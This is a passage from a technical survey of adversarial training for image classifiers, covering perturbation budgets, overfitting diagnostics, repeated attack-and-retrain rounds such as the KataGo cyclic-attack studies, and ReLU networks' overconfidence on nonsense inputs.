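Their best network processed 500 million images, equivalent to 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 epochs. It reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the latter nearly 30 points more than the 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues. The training mixture contained one real photograph for every seven artificial images, and the network trained on each real photograph about 1,250 times but on each artificial image only once or twice. Evidently, the network could repeat the real images many times and still become highly robust when most of its training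 images were new. The recipe also included weight averaging, slightly softened labels and the TRADES loss, so the result wasn't due to the data alone.

This is still the best result on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists the network first. Bunzel reports 75.28% for the most robust model, but that figure belongs to MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network. An attack adapted to the modification lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second.

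Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with further scaling, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best network used somewhat more than 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates roughly a billion times beyond their data and could easily be wrong.

A small test with people gives some independent support for the 90% limit. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or replaced it with something that looked like another class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. Some of the apparent shortfall therefore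 comes from invalid test images, and no amount of training should remove it.

### Telling the two failures apart

Comparing robust accuracy on the training images with robust accuracy on new images usually shows whether training was too short or too long. Low robust accuracy on new images alone doesn't. The numbers below are invented for a run in which the learning rate drops after epoch 100.

| Epoch | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, validation images | Clean accuracy, validation images |
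|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 35% | 68% |
| 60 | 46% | 43% | 77% |
| 100 | 48% | 44% | 79% |
| 105 | 58% | 52% | 82% |
| 150 | 75% | 47% | 84% |
| 200 | 88% | 43% | 85% |

Robust accuracy on the validation images is 43% at both epoch 60 and epoch 200. At epoch 60, it is three points lower than on the training images, and both numbers are still rising, so training should continue. At epoch 200, the gap is 45 points and validation accuracy has been falling for a long time, so more epochs would probably lower it further. The trainer should go back to the checkpoint from epoch 105 or start a new run with more data.

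Stopping at epoch 100 would be too early. Validation accuracy rises by only one point in the 40 epochs before it, but the drop in the learning rate then adds eight points. A flat curve is better evidence that training has finished if the learning rate has already dropped. With 1,000 validation images, chance alone can move each accuracy estimate by a point or two, so one slightly worse epoch is not enough to diagnose overfitting.

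If both curves stay low and flat after the learning rate drops, the network may be too small or the training attack too strong for it, and extra epochs are unlikely to help. Both curves should be measured with a multi-step attack. After catastrophic overfitting, a strong attack defeats the network even on its training images, whereas in robust overfitting, accuracy on those images stays high under attack.

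## How strong should the training perturbations be?

Besides the number of attack steps and epochs, a trainer has to choose the perturbation budget ε. A network trained with a small budget remains vulnerable to larger changes. A larger budget usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and if the budget is too large, training can fail altogether.

### The penalty in a linear model

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out how the budget affects logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. The model computes a score wᵀx + b from the pixels x, the weights w and a constant b. The margin is this score times the label y, which is +1 or −1, so it is positive when the answer is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is close to zero for a large positive margin and grows steadily as the margin becomes more negative.

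The attacker wants to lower the margin. FGSM does this as far as the budget allows, taking off ε times the absolute value of each pixel's weight. The total reduction is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ (the L1 norm) is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The loss under attack is therefore

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(y(w^\top x+b)\,-\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

FGSM is exact here, so extra attack steps would gain nothing. The formula in the 2014 paper mistakenly multiplied the penalty by the label y, which would have made the attack help the model on one of the two classes. Galloway and colleagues corrected the formula.

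A linear model with weights (4, −3, 1) and b = −1 gives the three-pixel image (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), whose label is +1, a margin of 2 − 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.2. The L1 norm of the weights is 8, so a budget of 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.8 and a budget of 0.25 lowers it by 2. The table also shows what happens if training multiplies the weights and b by ten.

| Budget | Margin | Loss | Margin, weights × 10 | Loss, weights × 10 |
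|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 12 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | −0.8 | 1.17 | −8 | 8.00 |

Larger weights nearly eliminate the loss at a budget of 0.1, even though the penalty also grows tenfold, but they increase it greatly at 0.25. The effect reverses at a budget of 1.2 / 8 = 0.15, the smallest change per pixel that brings this image to the point where the model's answer flips.

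### Does the penalty fade?

The adversarial penalty resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that weight decay always penalizes large weights, whereas the adversarial penalty is inside the loss function and can fade once the model makes confident predictions. They added that the penalty might not fade if the model underfits the data, in which case adversarial training would only make the fit worse.

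Adversarial training of maxout networks on MNIST worked well with ε = 0.25. But L1 weight decay on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left the network with more than 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve its accuracy on new images.

Galloway and colleagues replied that the penalty fades only if the predictions are confident and correct under attack, which requires small perturbations. They also objected that the 2014 paper had tried weight decay on a maxout network but not on logistic regression, the model in the derivation. So they trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. In the 2014 paper, logistic regression without adversarial training had 1.6% error on clean digits and 99% under FGSM at 0.25.

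With FGSM training at a strength of 0.25, the model correctly classified about 96% of clean digits and 71% of attacked ones, but Galloway and colleagues considered the solution degenerate. Early in training, the penalty from adversarial training acted like weight decay and shrank the weights until few were far from zero. The remaining weights did not look like a sensible template for either digit, and an attacker could defeat the model by completely changing a few well-chosen pixels. L1 weight decay gave about the same clean accuracy but only 57% accuracy under FGSM, so adversarial training was better against the attack used in training.

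Training with perturbations of up to 0.5 failed completely. This is weak evidence against adversarial training, because perturbations that large can turn any digit into a uniform grey square.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, give the exact condition under which the penalty fades. They assume some linear classifier classifies every training example correctly. Let γ be the largest perturbation budget at which a linear classifier can still do so.

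- If ε is below γ, training can bring the loss under attack as close to zero as it likes by increasing the weights, so the penalty fades.
- If ε is above γ, every linear classifier fails on at least one attacked example. The loss then has a single lowest point, and adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights.

Each side was therefore right for some budgets. In the test with 3s and 7s, an exact attack still fooled the trained model on 29% of images, so a budget of 0.25 was very probably above γ and the penalty could not fade.

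The condition also affects how long to train. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that with an L2 budget below γ, adversarial training can reach a robust linear classifier in far fewer updates than ordinary training might need. But it needs more updates as the budget approaches γ. In a similar bound from Li and colleagues, halving the gap between the budget and γ roughly quadruples the updates needed for the same guarantee.

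### From linear models to deep networks

We can infer little about a deep network from the value of γ for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network can at least represent a function that gives constant answers around each training image but different answers for different images, which a linear model can't do. For example, the PGD-trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues withstood most strong attacks at a budget of 0.3, although it had to tell ten digits apart instead of two.

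Deep networks have a similar threshold, but it differs from image to image. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) considers each image's distance from the decision boundary, which is the smallest change that makes the network wrong. If the perturbation budget is no larger than this distance, lowering the loss under attack raises a lower bound on the distance. If the budget is larger, training raises only an upper bound, and the image can end up closer to the boundary than before.

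They found signs of this on CIFAR-10. After PGD training with an L2 budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the sampled training images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, while others were farther away than the budget required. The network had become very robust on easy images but only slightly more robust on hard ones.

Weight decay seems less able to replace adversarial training in deep networks. Galloway and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with both, and it was more accurate than the much larger PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues only when the attack budget exceeded about 40/255, where both networks did poorly. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that reducing weight decay during adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean and attacked images.

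### Each network does best near its own budget

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of five perturbation budgets, then tested each network at all five with a 20-step PGD attack. The table lists budgets in brightness levels out of 255.

| Training budget | Clean | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 4 | Tested at 8 |
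|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.09%** | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 93.09% | **86.80%** | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2 | 91.11% | 85.81% | **79.28%** | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | **65.71%** | **43.10%** |

In nearly every column, the network trained at that column's perturbation budget has the best result, shown in bold. The one exception is at 4/255, where it is 0.2 points behind. Raising the training budget from 1/255 to 8/255 increases accuracy at 8/255 by 22.6 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 9 points.

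A larger budget lowers clean accuracy because it makes some useful clues unreliable. Suppose a faint texture makes certain pixels three levels brighter in photographs of cats and three levels darker in photographs of dogs. An attacker with a budget of one level can weaken this texture but not remove it, so a network trained at 1/255 can still use it. With eight levels, the attacker can replace the cat texture with the dog texture. A network trained at 8/255 therefore has to learn to ignore the texture, even on clean images, where it would help.

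A small training budget causes the opposite problem. Training doesn't directly teach the network to resist changes larger than the budget, so the decision boundary may lie just outside it. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) describes the concern that accuracy drops sharply there, at a "robustness cliff". The decline is more gradual in Hou and Liu's results, but the accuracy of the network trained at 1/255 still falls by 36 points as the attack grows from 1/255 to 4/255.

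Trainers might therefore choose a budget slightly above the one they expect in an attack. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* tested this on CIFAR-10. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 9.6/255 increased robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50.80% to 51.81% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.85% to 83.60%. When training included 500,000 extra images, the larger budget raised robust accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

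Much larger perturbation budgets have far greater drawbacks. Ding and colleagues compared several ways of setting the budget and tested each network with many PGD attacks, including some made against other networks.

| Training budget | Clean | Tested at 8/255 | Tested at 16/255 | Tested at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| Fixed at 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
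| Fixed at 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| Growing to 24/255 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% |
| Set for each image, up to 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |

Doubling the fixed budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and brought no benefit at 8/255. At 24/255 the network did little better than guessing among the ten classes. Zhao and Bagchi saw a similar failure at 24/255 when they fine-tuned all the weights of a pretrained network, with both FGSM and PGD.

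If the perturbations are large enough, no training method can help, because the attack changes what the picture shows. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) considers an L-infinity budget of 0.125 (about 32/255) large enough to do this on CIFAR-10.

For a given network and dataset, clean accuracy trades off against robust accuracy, but better resources can improve both. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network was built to resist attacks at 8/255, yet it was slightly more accurate on clean images than the network Hou and Liu trained at 1/255.

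### Budgets that grow during training

If a large budget does harm when images are still close to the decision boundary, the trainer can start with a small one. Ding and colleagues raised the budget evenly from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, which increased clean accuracy to 58.36%, from 10.90% with a fixed budget of 24/255. Since the same network could learn something much better, the fixed budget failed at least partly because of poor optimisation. But even with the growing budget, accuracy against perturbations of 24/255 was only 9.66%, no better than guessing. At 8/255 and 16/255, a growing budget made little difference.

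Increasing the perturbation budget during training helps more when fine-tuning a network that has never had adversarial training. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed budget delays learning of the new task. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy on clean validation images didn't pass 5% until about epoch 10 on a dataset of everyday objects, and until after epoch 30 on a harder dataset of aircraft types. Longer delays were associated with worse final accuracy. A strong attack can therefore leave too few epochs for useful learning, even if the total looks sufficient.

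Their remedy starts with clean images and steadily raises the perturbation budget to its target. With one pretrained network and a target of 4/255, this schedule raised clean accuracy on the aircraft dataset from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. The gains were less consistent on easier tasks. On a dataset of dog breeds with a target of 8/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 46.05% to 60.49% but lowered robust accuracy from 11.08% to 8.73%. Average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target still rose, so the schedule improved resistance to weaker attacks while reducing it against the strongest.

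Waiting a long time to start adversarial training can also reduce robustness. Kurakin and colleagues trained ImageNet models for about 150,000 updates and delayed adversarial training by up to 40,000 of them. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy under large one-step attacks fell by up to 4 percentage points.

### Budgets set for each image

One schedule for the whole dataset still treats easy and hard images alike. Several methods give each image its own budget instead:

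- *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) usually begins with about 10 epochs at one shared budget. It then raises an image's budget if the network withstands a slightly larger attack, and lowers it if the network fails at the current budget.
- *CAT* (2020) starts every image at zero and raises its budget only when a slightly larger attack fails, up to a fixed maximum.
- The method of Ding and colleagues searches for the smallest change that fools the network and trains on that.

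Suppose one image is 3/255 from the decision boundary and another is 12/255 away. A fixed training budget of 8/255 is too large for the first image and too small for the network to learn much from the second. Methods that set the budget for each image would use about 3/255 for the first and more for the second, and adjust both as the network changes.

Such methods can reduce the trade-off. In Ding and colleagues' table, the network trained with individual budgets nearly matched the one trained at 8/255 on clean images and beat it by 6.6 points against attacks at 16/255. Changing the loss can help as much. In the same tests, TRADES reached an accuracy of 84.92% on clean images, 52.92% against attacks at 8/255 and 18.23% at 16/255.

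Individual budgets may also reduce robust overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes this to the smaller budgets for hard images, which keep the network from fitting examples it can't yet learn properly. However, the network then never trains on the full attack for those images. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports better robustness on several datasets when budgets depend on how vulnerable each image is.

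### Random budgets and a network that takes the budget as an input

A simpler option is to draw the budget at random for each image, as Kurakin and colleagues did on ImageNet. They used a bell curve centred on zero, so small budgets were more common than large ones. Hou and Liu tried uniformly random budgets on CIFAR-10. Switching from a fixed budget of 8/255 to random budgets raised clean accuracy from 84.07% to 87.59% but lowered accuracy against 8/255 attacks from 43.10% to 39.21%.

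Hou and Liu then built a network that takes the budget as an input alongside the image. A small module converts the budget into a list of sine and cosine values and uses them to compute how much to scale and shift the signals inside the main network. The main weights stay the same for every budget, and the module adds 4.6% more parameters. During training, the budget varies and the network receives the correct value each time.

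At test time, someone must give the network the attack's budget, or zero if there is no attack. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 when this value is right and when it is wrong.

| Budget given to the network | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
| Always 0 | 93.85% | 86.60% | 74.50% | 44.93% | 11.68% |
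| Always 8/255 | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% |

With the correct budget, this one network beats all five separately trained ones at every attack strength and falls behind only on clean images. But on Tiny-ImageNet, with a larger network, it reached 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network trained at that budget.

The 93.85% on clean images and the 45.16% under attack also come from different settings, and an operator facing a real attacker won't know which one to use. If the operator wrongly assumes there is no attack, accuracy at 8/255 falls to 11.68%. Always assuming 8/255 is safer and still beats ordinary training at that budget in every column, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by 6.4 points. Hou and Liu leave estimating an unknown budget to future work.

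## Do repeated rounds of attack and retraining close the gaps?

Attack steps, epochs and perturbation budgets all describe a single training run, whereas attack-and-retrain rounds span several. Someone attacks the finished model, retrains it on the failures and attacks it again, possibly in a different way.

Repeated attack and retraining may converge, with each search finding fewer failures until even a thorough one finds none. The process may instead cycle, with each repair reopening a weakness that an earlier round had fixed. Or the model may keep failing against each new attack even though it resists all the earlier ones. Testing the newest model against both old and new attackers helps distinguish these outcomes.

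| Outcome | Old attackers | New attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Fail | Fail, even after a thorough search |
| Cycling | Some succeed again | Succeed |
| Unending supply | Fail | Succeed |

Convergence is the hardest to establish, because a search can find no failures even when some remain. For example, *CHASE* (2026) reports that gains shrank over three rounds with a language model. This is consistent with convergence, but it would also happen if the attacker had stopped finding useful attacks.

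### Repairs that bring back old weaknesses

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that the loop of attack and retraining can cycle forever even with a linear classifier. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and one input value averages 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1. The attacker may shift that value by up to 0.02.

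A classifier trained on clean data gives this value a positive weight. The attacker then lowers the value's average in class +1 from 0.01 to −0.01. After retraining on the attacked examples, the classifier gives the value a negative weight. Now the attacker does better by raising the average in class +1 from 0.01 to 0.03. Retraining makes the weight positive again, and the attacker repeats the first attack.

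Balcan and colleagues show that such flips affect every input value whose average is smaller than the attacker's budget. If there are enough of these values, the weights never converge. A robust solution does exist, in which the classifier ignores all of them. That solution is stable if the attacker shifts each average to exactly zero, because the classifier then has nothing to learn from these values. But the strongest attack pushes each average past zero, which gives the classifier a new, misleading signal to learn.

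Keeping old examples should therefore help. In this case, three batches averaging −0.01 and one averaging 0.03 have a combined average of zero, so the value doesn't help a classifier trained on all four.

Balcan and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with an attack budget of 64/255. In each round, they made one set of attacked images and then updated the weights five times. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20%, compared with about 80% for a method that recomputed the exact worst case as the weights changed. With only one weight update per round, the two methods did about equally well. The cycling got worse as the classifier fitted each fixed attack more closely. This is a good reason to make new adversarial examples at every update, as Goodfellow and colleagues did.

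Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, saw forgetting and relearning in a simulated wind farm with two turbines. A controller steers the turbines to increase their total power, while an adversary falsifies the sensor readings. In one version of the training loop, called the arms race, each controller trained only against the latest adversary. Performance with accurate sensors fell to its lowest point in round 4 and recovered after round 6, but the controller from round 9 again performed poorly without an adversary. Quick and colleagues think none of the three versions they tried would ever converge.

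The arms race still produced the study's most robust controller, in round 7. Even in its worst result, it yielded about 8% more power than a standard control strategy, while two rival controllers had worst-case losses of 32% and 39%. These figures cover only a few selected adversaries, and arms-race adversaries usually beat the controllers they had trained against. Still, the round 7 result is a reason to save the model from every round, since the last one may not be the best.

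### Thirty rounds of generated digits

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, repeated attack and retraining for 30 rounds on MNIST and found no sign that the attacks were running out. Their attacker was a generator, a network that turns random numbers and a chosen digit into an image. They first trained it to draw realistic digits, then rewarded it for images that also fooled the classifier. These images are new drawings, so no perturbation budget applies, and the chosen digit serves as the correct label.

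Each round had three stages:

1. Reset the generator to the version that draws ordinary digits, and train it for 5,000 updates against the current classifier.
2. Generate 80,000 images and add them to a pool with those from all earlier rounds.
3. Train the classifier on the whole pool until it gets almost every image right.

In the first few rounds, the share of generated images that fooled the classifier rose to more than 80% each time the generator was retrained. After 30 rounds, when the pool held about 2.4 million images, retraining the generator still let it fool the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues had run a similar loop for 15 rounds with nonsense images.

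Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the classifier kept training on the old images and classified nearly all of them correctly. A comparison with an older attack suggests that the generator adapted instead. Adversarial training quickly stopped the older attack, which searches for misleading images with a generator that never changes in response to the classifier. The classifier could learn to handle everything a fixed generator produced, but a generator that retrained could switch to other kinds of images.

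Labelling errors may exaggerate the result. In a related test against a different classifier, people saw the intended digit in only about 80% of the successful attack images. If the generator tries to draw a 4 and produces a 9, the classifier's correct answer counts as a mistake, and the next round trains it on the wrong label. Dunn and colleagues report no human check of the images from the 30-round experiment.

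### Nine rounds of Go

The board game Go avoids this labelling problem because its rules determine who won. It also gives the attacker only a limited set of legal moves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues therefore expected Go to be a favourable setting for robustness (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

They worked with KataGo, at the time the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. But in 2023, Wang and colleagues had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary uses a "cyclic attack", in which it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group and then captures the whole ring. It is not good at Go in general and loses to human amateurs.

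Tseng and colleagues started from this adversary and the KataGo network it had beaten. In each round, they first trained the defender until its win rate levelled off, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then they froze the defender and trained the adversary to beat it, usually raising the defender's visits as the adversary improved. The adversary could run the defender's network on any position but could not see its weights or gradients.

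After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier adversaries in most games, provided it used at least 16 visits. Tseng and colleagues then tested it against three adversaries that it had not trained on. The first was the ninth-round adversary, which continued training from the eighth. The other two were trained without access to the defenders from earlier rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and the other started from the finished version.

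| Adversary | New training, in GPU-days | Games won against the final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 1,005 | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Fresh, from the early version | About 1,240 | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Fresh, from the finished version | 211 | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

The first fresh adversary took 1,401 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), including the training of its starting version. That is roughly a fifth of the 6,600 or so GPU-days that the defender's robustness training took, including the compute for the adversaries it used. The adversary took less than 5% of the defender's total of 28,296 GPU-days, but this figure understates the attack's relative compute because about 21,700 of those GPU-days went into KataGo's ordinary training.

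KataGo's developers had meanwhile been running their own, slower rounds of retraining. From December 2022, they included a small share of training games that started from positions typical of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against the December 2023 network. One used another cyclic attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other won 91% at 512 visits with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

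In February 2024, the developers added positions from both adversaries to the training data. By May, the first adversary's win rate had fallen to 3% and the second's to zero. But an older cyclic adversary, trained for another 293 GPU-days, beat the May network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits.

### Poor generalisation, not forgetting

Old adversaries did not start winning again, which suggests that the defender had not forgotten its earlier defences. Each network trained on a sliding window of recent games, and the defender's window was large enough to keep games from every earlier round. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it helped the defender retain those defences.

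The attacks that succeeded were mostly new versions of the old one. All nine adversaries from the loop captured a ring of stones, but the ring's size, its position, and the group inside it varied. The ninth adversary tended to use a very small inner group. The first fresh adversary built its ring from pairs of stones that are normally hard to separate, and left many of its own stones open to immediate capture.

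These differences hardly matter to a human player. Someone who understands the danger can capture the group inside the ring before losing the ring itself, and this works against all the versions. The defender seems to have learned how to respond to particular arrangements without learning the general idea. Ordinary games rarely contain such rings, so they do little to fill the gaps.

A different network architecture did not solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

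### Were nine rounds too few?

The figure of nine rounds may overstate how much the defender practised against strong attacks. Training the nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defender over nine rounds took only 282. To save computation, Tseng and colleagues kept attack rounds 6 and 8 short, and those adversaries never trained against more than 16 visits. The adversary from round 5 was also weak. As a result, in three of the nine defence rounds, the defender trained against an adversary that had little success against the previous defender.

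There are also signs of progress. The first adversary reached 1,024 visits after 238 GPU-days of training, while the eighth reached only 16 after 308 GPU-days. Both fresh adversaries nearly always lost when the defended network used 4,096 visits. Extra search alone probably doesn't explain those losses, because the original adversary beat the undefended network in 72% of games even at ten million visits.

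However, the slow attack rounds are poor evidence of convergence. The ninth adversary beat every defender in the series, even at high visit counts, though someone who stopped after round 8 could have concluded that attacks were nearly exhausted. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weaker adversaries had got stuck refining the first tactic that partly worked. Training progress is also hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits.

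At low visits, the nine rounds do not seem to have increased the compute needed for an attack. The first fresh adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended network. The defender also lost some ordinary playing strength. When both used 4,096 visits, the undefended network beat it in 66% of games.

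More rounds would therefore probably have made successful attacks harder to find at high visits, but we can't estimate from the results how many would be enough. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, since defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. They think the main need is for faster ways to find varied attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained language-model attackers and defenders together on a much larger scale, and they still describe robustness as "far from solved".

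### Testing with a newly trained attacker

A model's results against past attackers are like its accuracy on training data, because it was trained against those attackers and they can't adapt to what it learned. A newly trained attacker tests whether the defence also works against attacks chosen to exploit its remaining weaknesses. The tester freezes the final model, trains an attacker against it, and reports the attacker's success rate and the computation used.

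In a follow-up on Go, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined KataGo's type of network with transformer layers, which lowered the estimated chance of a successful cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 existing games played by the original adversary, which had trained against a different network. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had also resisted the original adversary, losing only 2.5% of games at 512 visits, but an adapted adversary later beat it at a much higher search setting.

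*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the fresh-attacker test to agents that play a fighting game. Some agents had gone through league training, which uses varied opponents to prevent narrow strategies. New opponents trained against a frozen copy of each agent until they stopped improving. They then beat the league-trained agents about 94% of the time and agents from a simpler training method 91–96% of the time (depending on which side they played). Practice against many opponents had therefore not made the agents clearly harder to exploit.

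The new attacker also needs settings that suit the model under test. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests 432 learned attackers, each with different settings, against six defences. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. A tester who reuses settings that defeated an earlier model may therefore run a weak attack and wrongly conclude that the new model is robust.

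Even a well-designed fresh attacker can miss weaknesses. At 4,096 visits, the two fresh Go adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games. Those results alone would have suggested that the final defender was robust at that level of search, but the ninth-round adversary won 59% at the same setting. A thorough test should therefore use attackers with different starting points, including some that continue from earlier successful attacks, and judge the model by the most successful attacker.

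## Does adversarial training help against nonsense inputs?

The min-max objective leaves out nonsense inputs because it covers only small neighbourhoods around labelled training images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the neighbourhoods of all 50,000 training images together fill less than one part in 10^3,689 of the space of possible images.

The network still assigns a class to every input, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this is why nonsense can fool it. A classifier learns boundaries that divide the whole input space among its classes, so the region it assigns to "frog" may be much larger than the region that frog photographs occupy. An image deep inside the frog region can be confidently labeled a frog even if it looks nothing like one.

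Nguyen and colleagues thought generative models might be harder to fool, because they also estimate how probable an input is and could discount their answers for improbable ones. But *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites later findings that generative models can rate inputs unrelated to their training data as highly probable.

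### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein and colleagues proved that a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) becomes ever more confident along almost any direction away from the data. The proof has three steps:

1. As long as no ReLU switches between outputting zero and passing its input on, every class score is a linear function of the input. The possible on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions.
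2. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a straight line away from the all-black image. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the raw score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is a list of weights and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of the others at a steady rate.

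The network's confidence in the leading class k is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k-v_l)^\top x \,+\, a_l-a_k}}$$

Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, so the confidence approaches 100%. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights in a region, and in a trained network they hardly ever do.

If three classes have scores of 0.9α, 0.5α and 0.1α, the network's confidence in the leading class is 47% at α = 1, 98% at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 20. A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant, but dividing by 2 would only raise the α at which the network reaches 98% from 10 to 20.

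The proof depends on the network's architecture rather than its training, so it also covers adversarially trained ReLU networks. More attack steps or epochs can change how quickly the top class's score outgrows the others, but they can't stop the confidence from approaching 100%.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Its pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit helps by multiplying random noise by α until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, so the researchers clipped the values to between 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 network still labelled 99.9% of the clipped images with more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88%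 of the pixel values to 1, which leaves a mostly white picture with coloured specks.

The limits on pixel values therefore don't protect an ordinary network, but they make the problem finite, so training could in principle teach the network to have low confidence on nearly all nonsense images.

### The 2014 experiments with noise

Goodfellow and colleagues had already attributed nonsense errors to linear behaviour, because linear models make more extreme predictions farther from their data. Their MNIST test used 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise. These samples have a typical L2 length of √784 = 28, which equals that of a completely white image and exceeds that of any handwritten digit. They counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. For CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 samples of 3,072 values each.

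| Model | Dataset | Errors on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate detector for each digit | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear model (softmax regression) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The linear model's errors show that the problem isn't limited to deep networks. A radial basis function network made no errors because its units respond only to inputs close to stored points, so it favours no class when an input is far from all of them. However, such networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions that both resisted attacks and fitted the training data well.

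They then trained a maxout network on Gaussian noise as well as digits. Its error rate on noise fell to zero, and its accuracy on clean digits did not drop. But the network was still vulnerable when they altered the noise with a single FGSM step. They don't give an error rate for this test, so we can't tell how much of the original failure came back.
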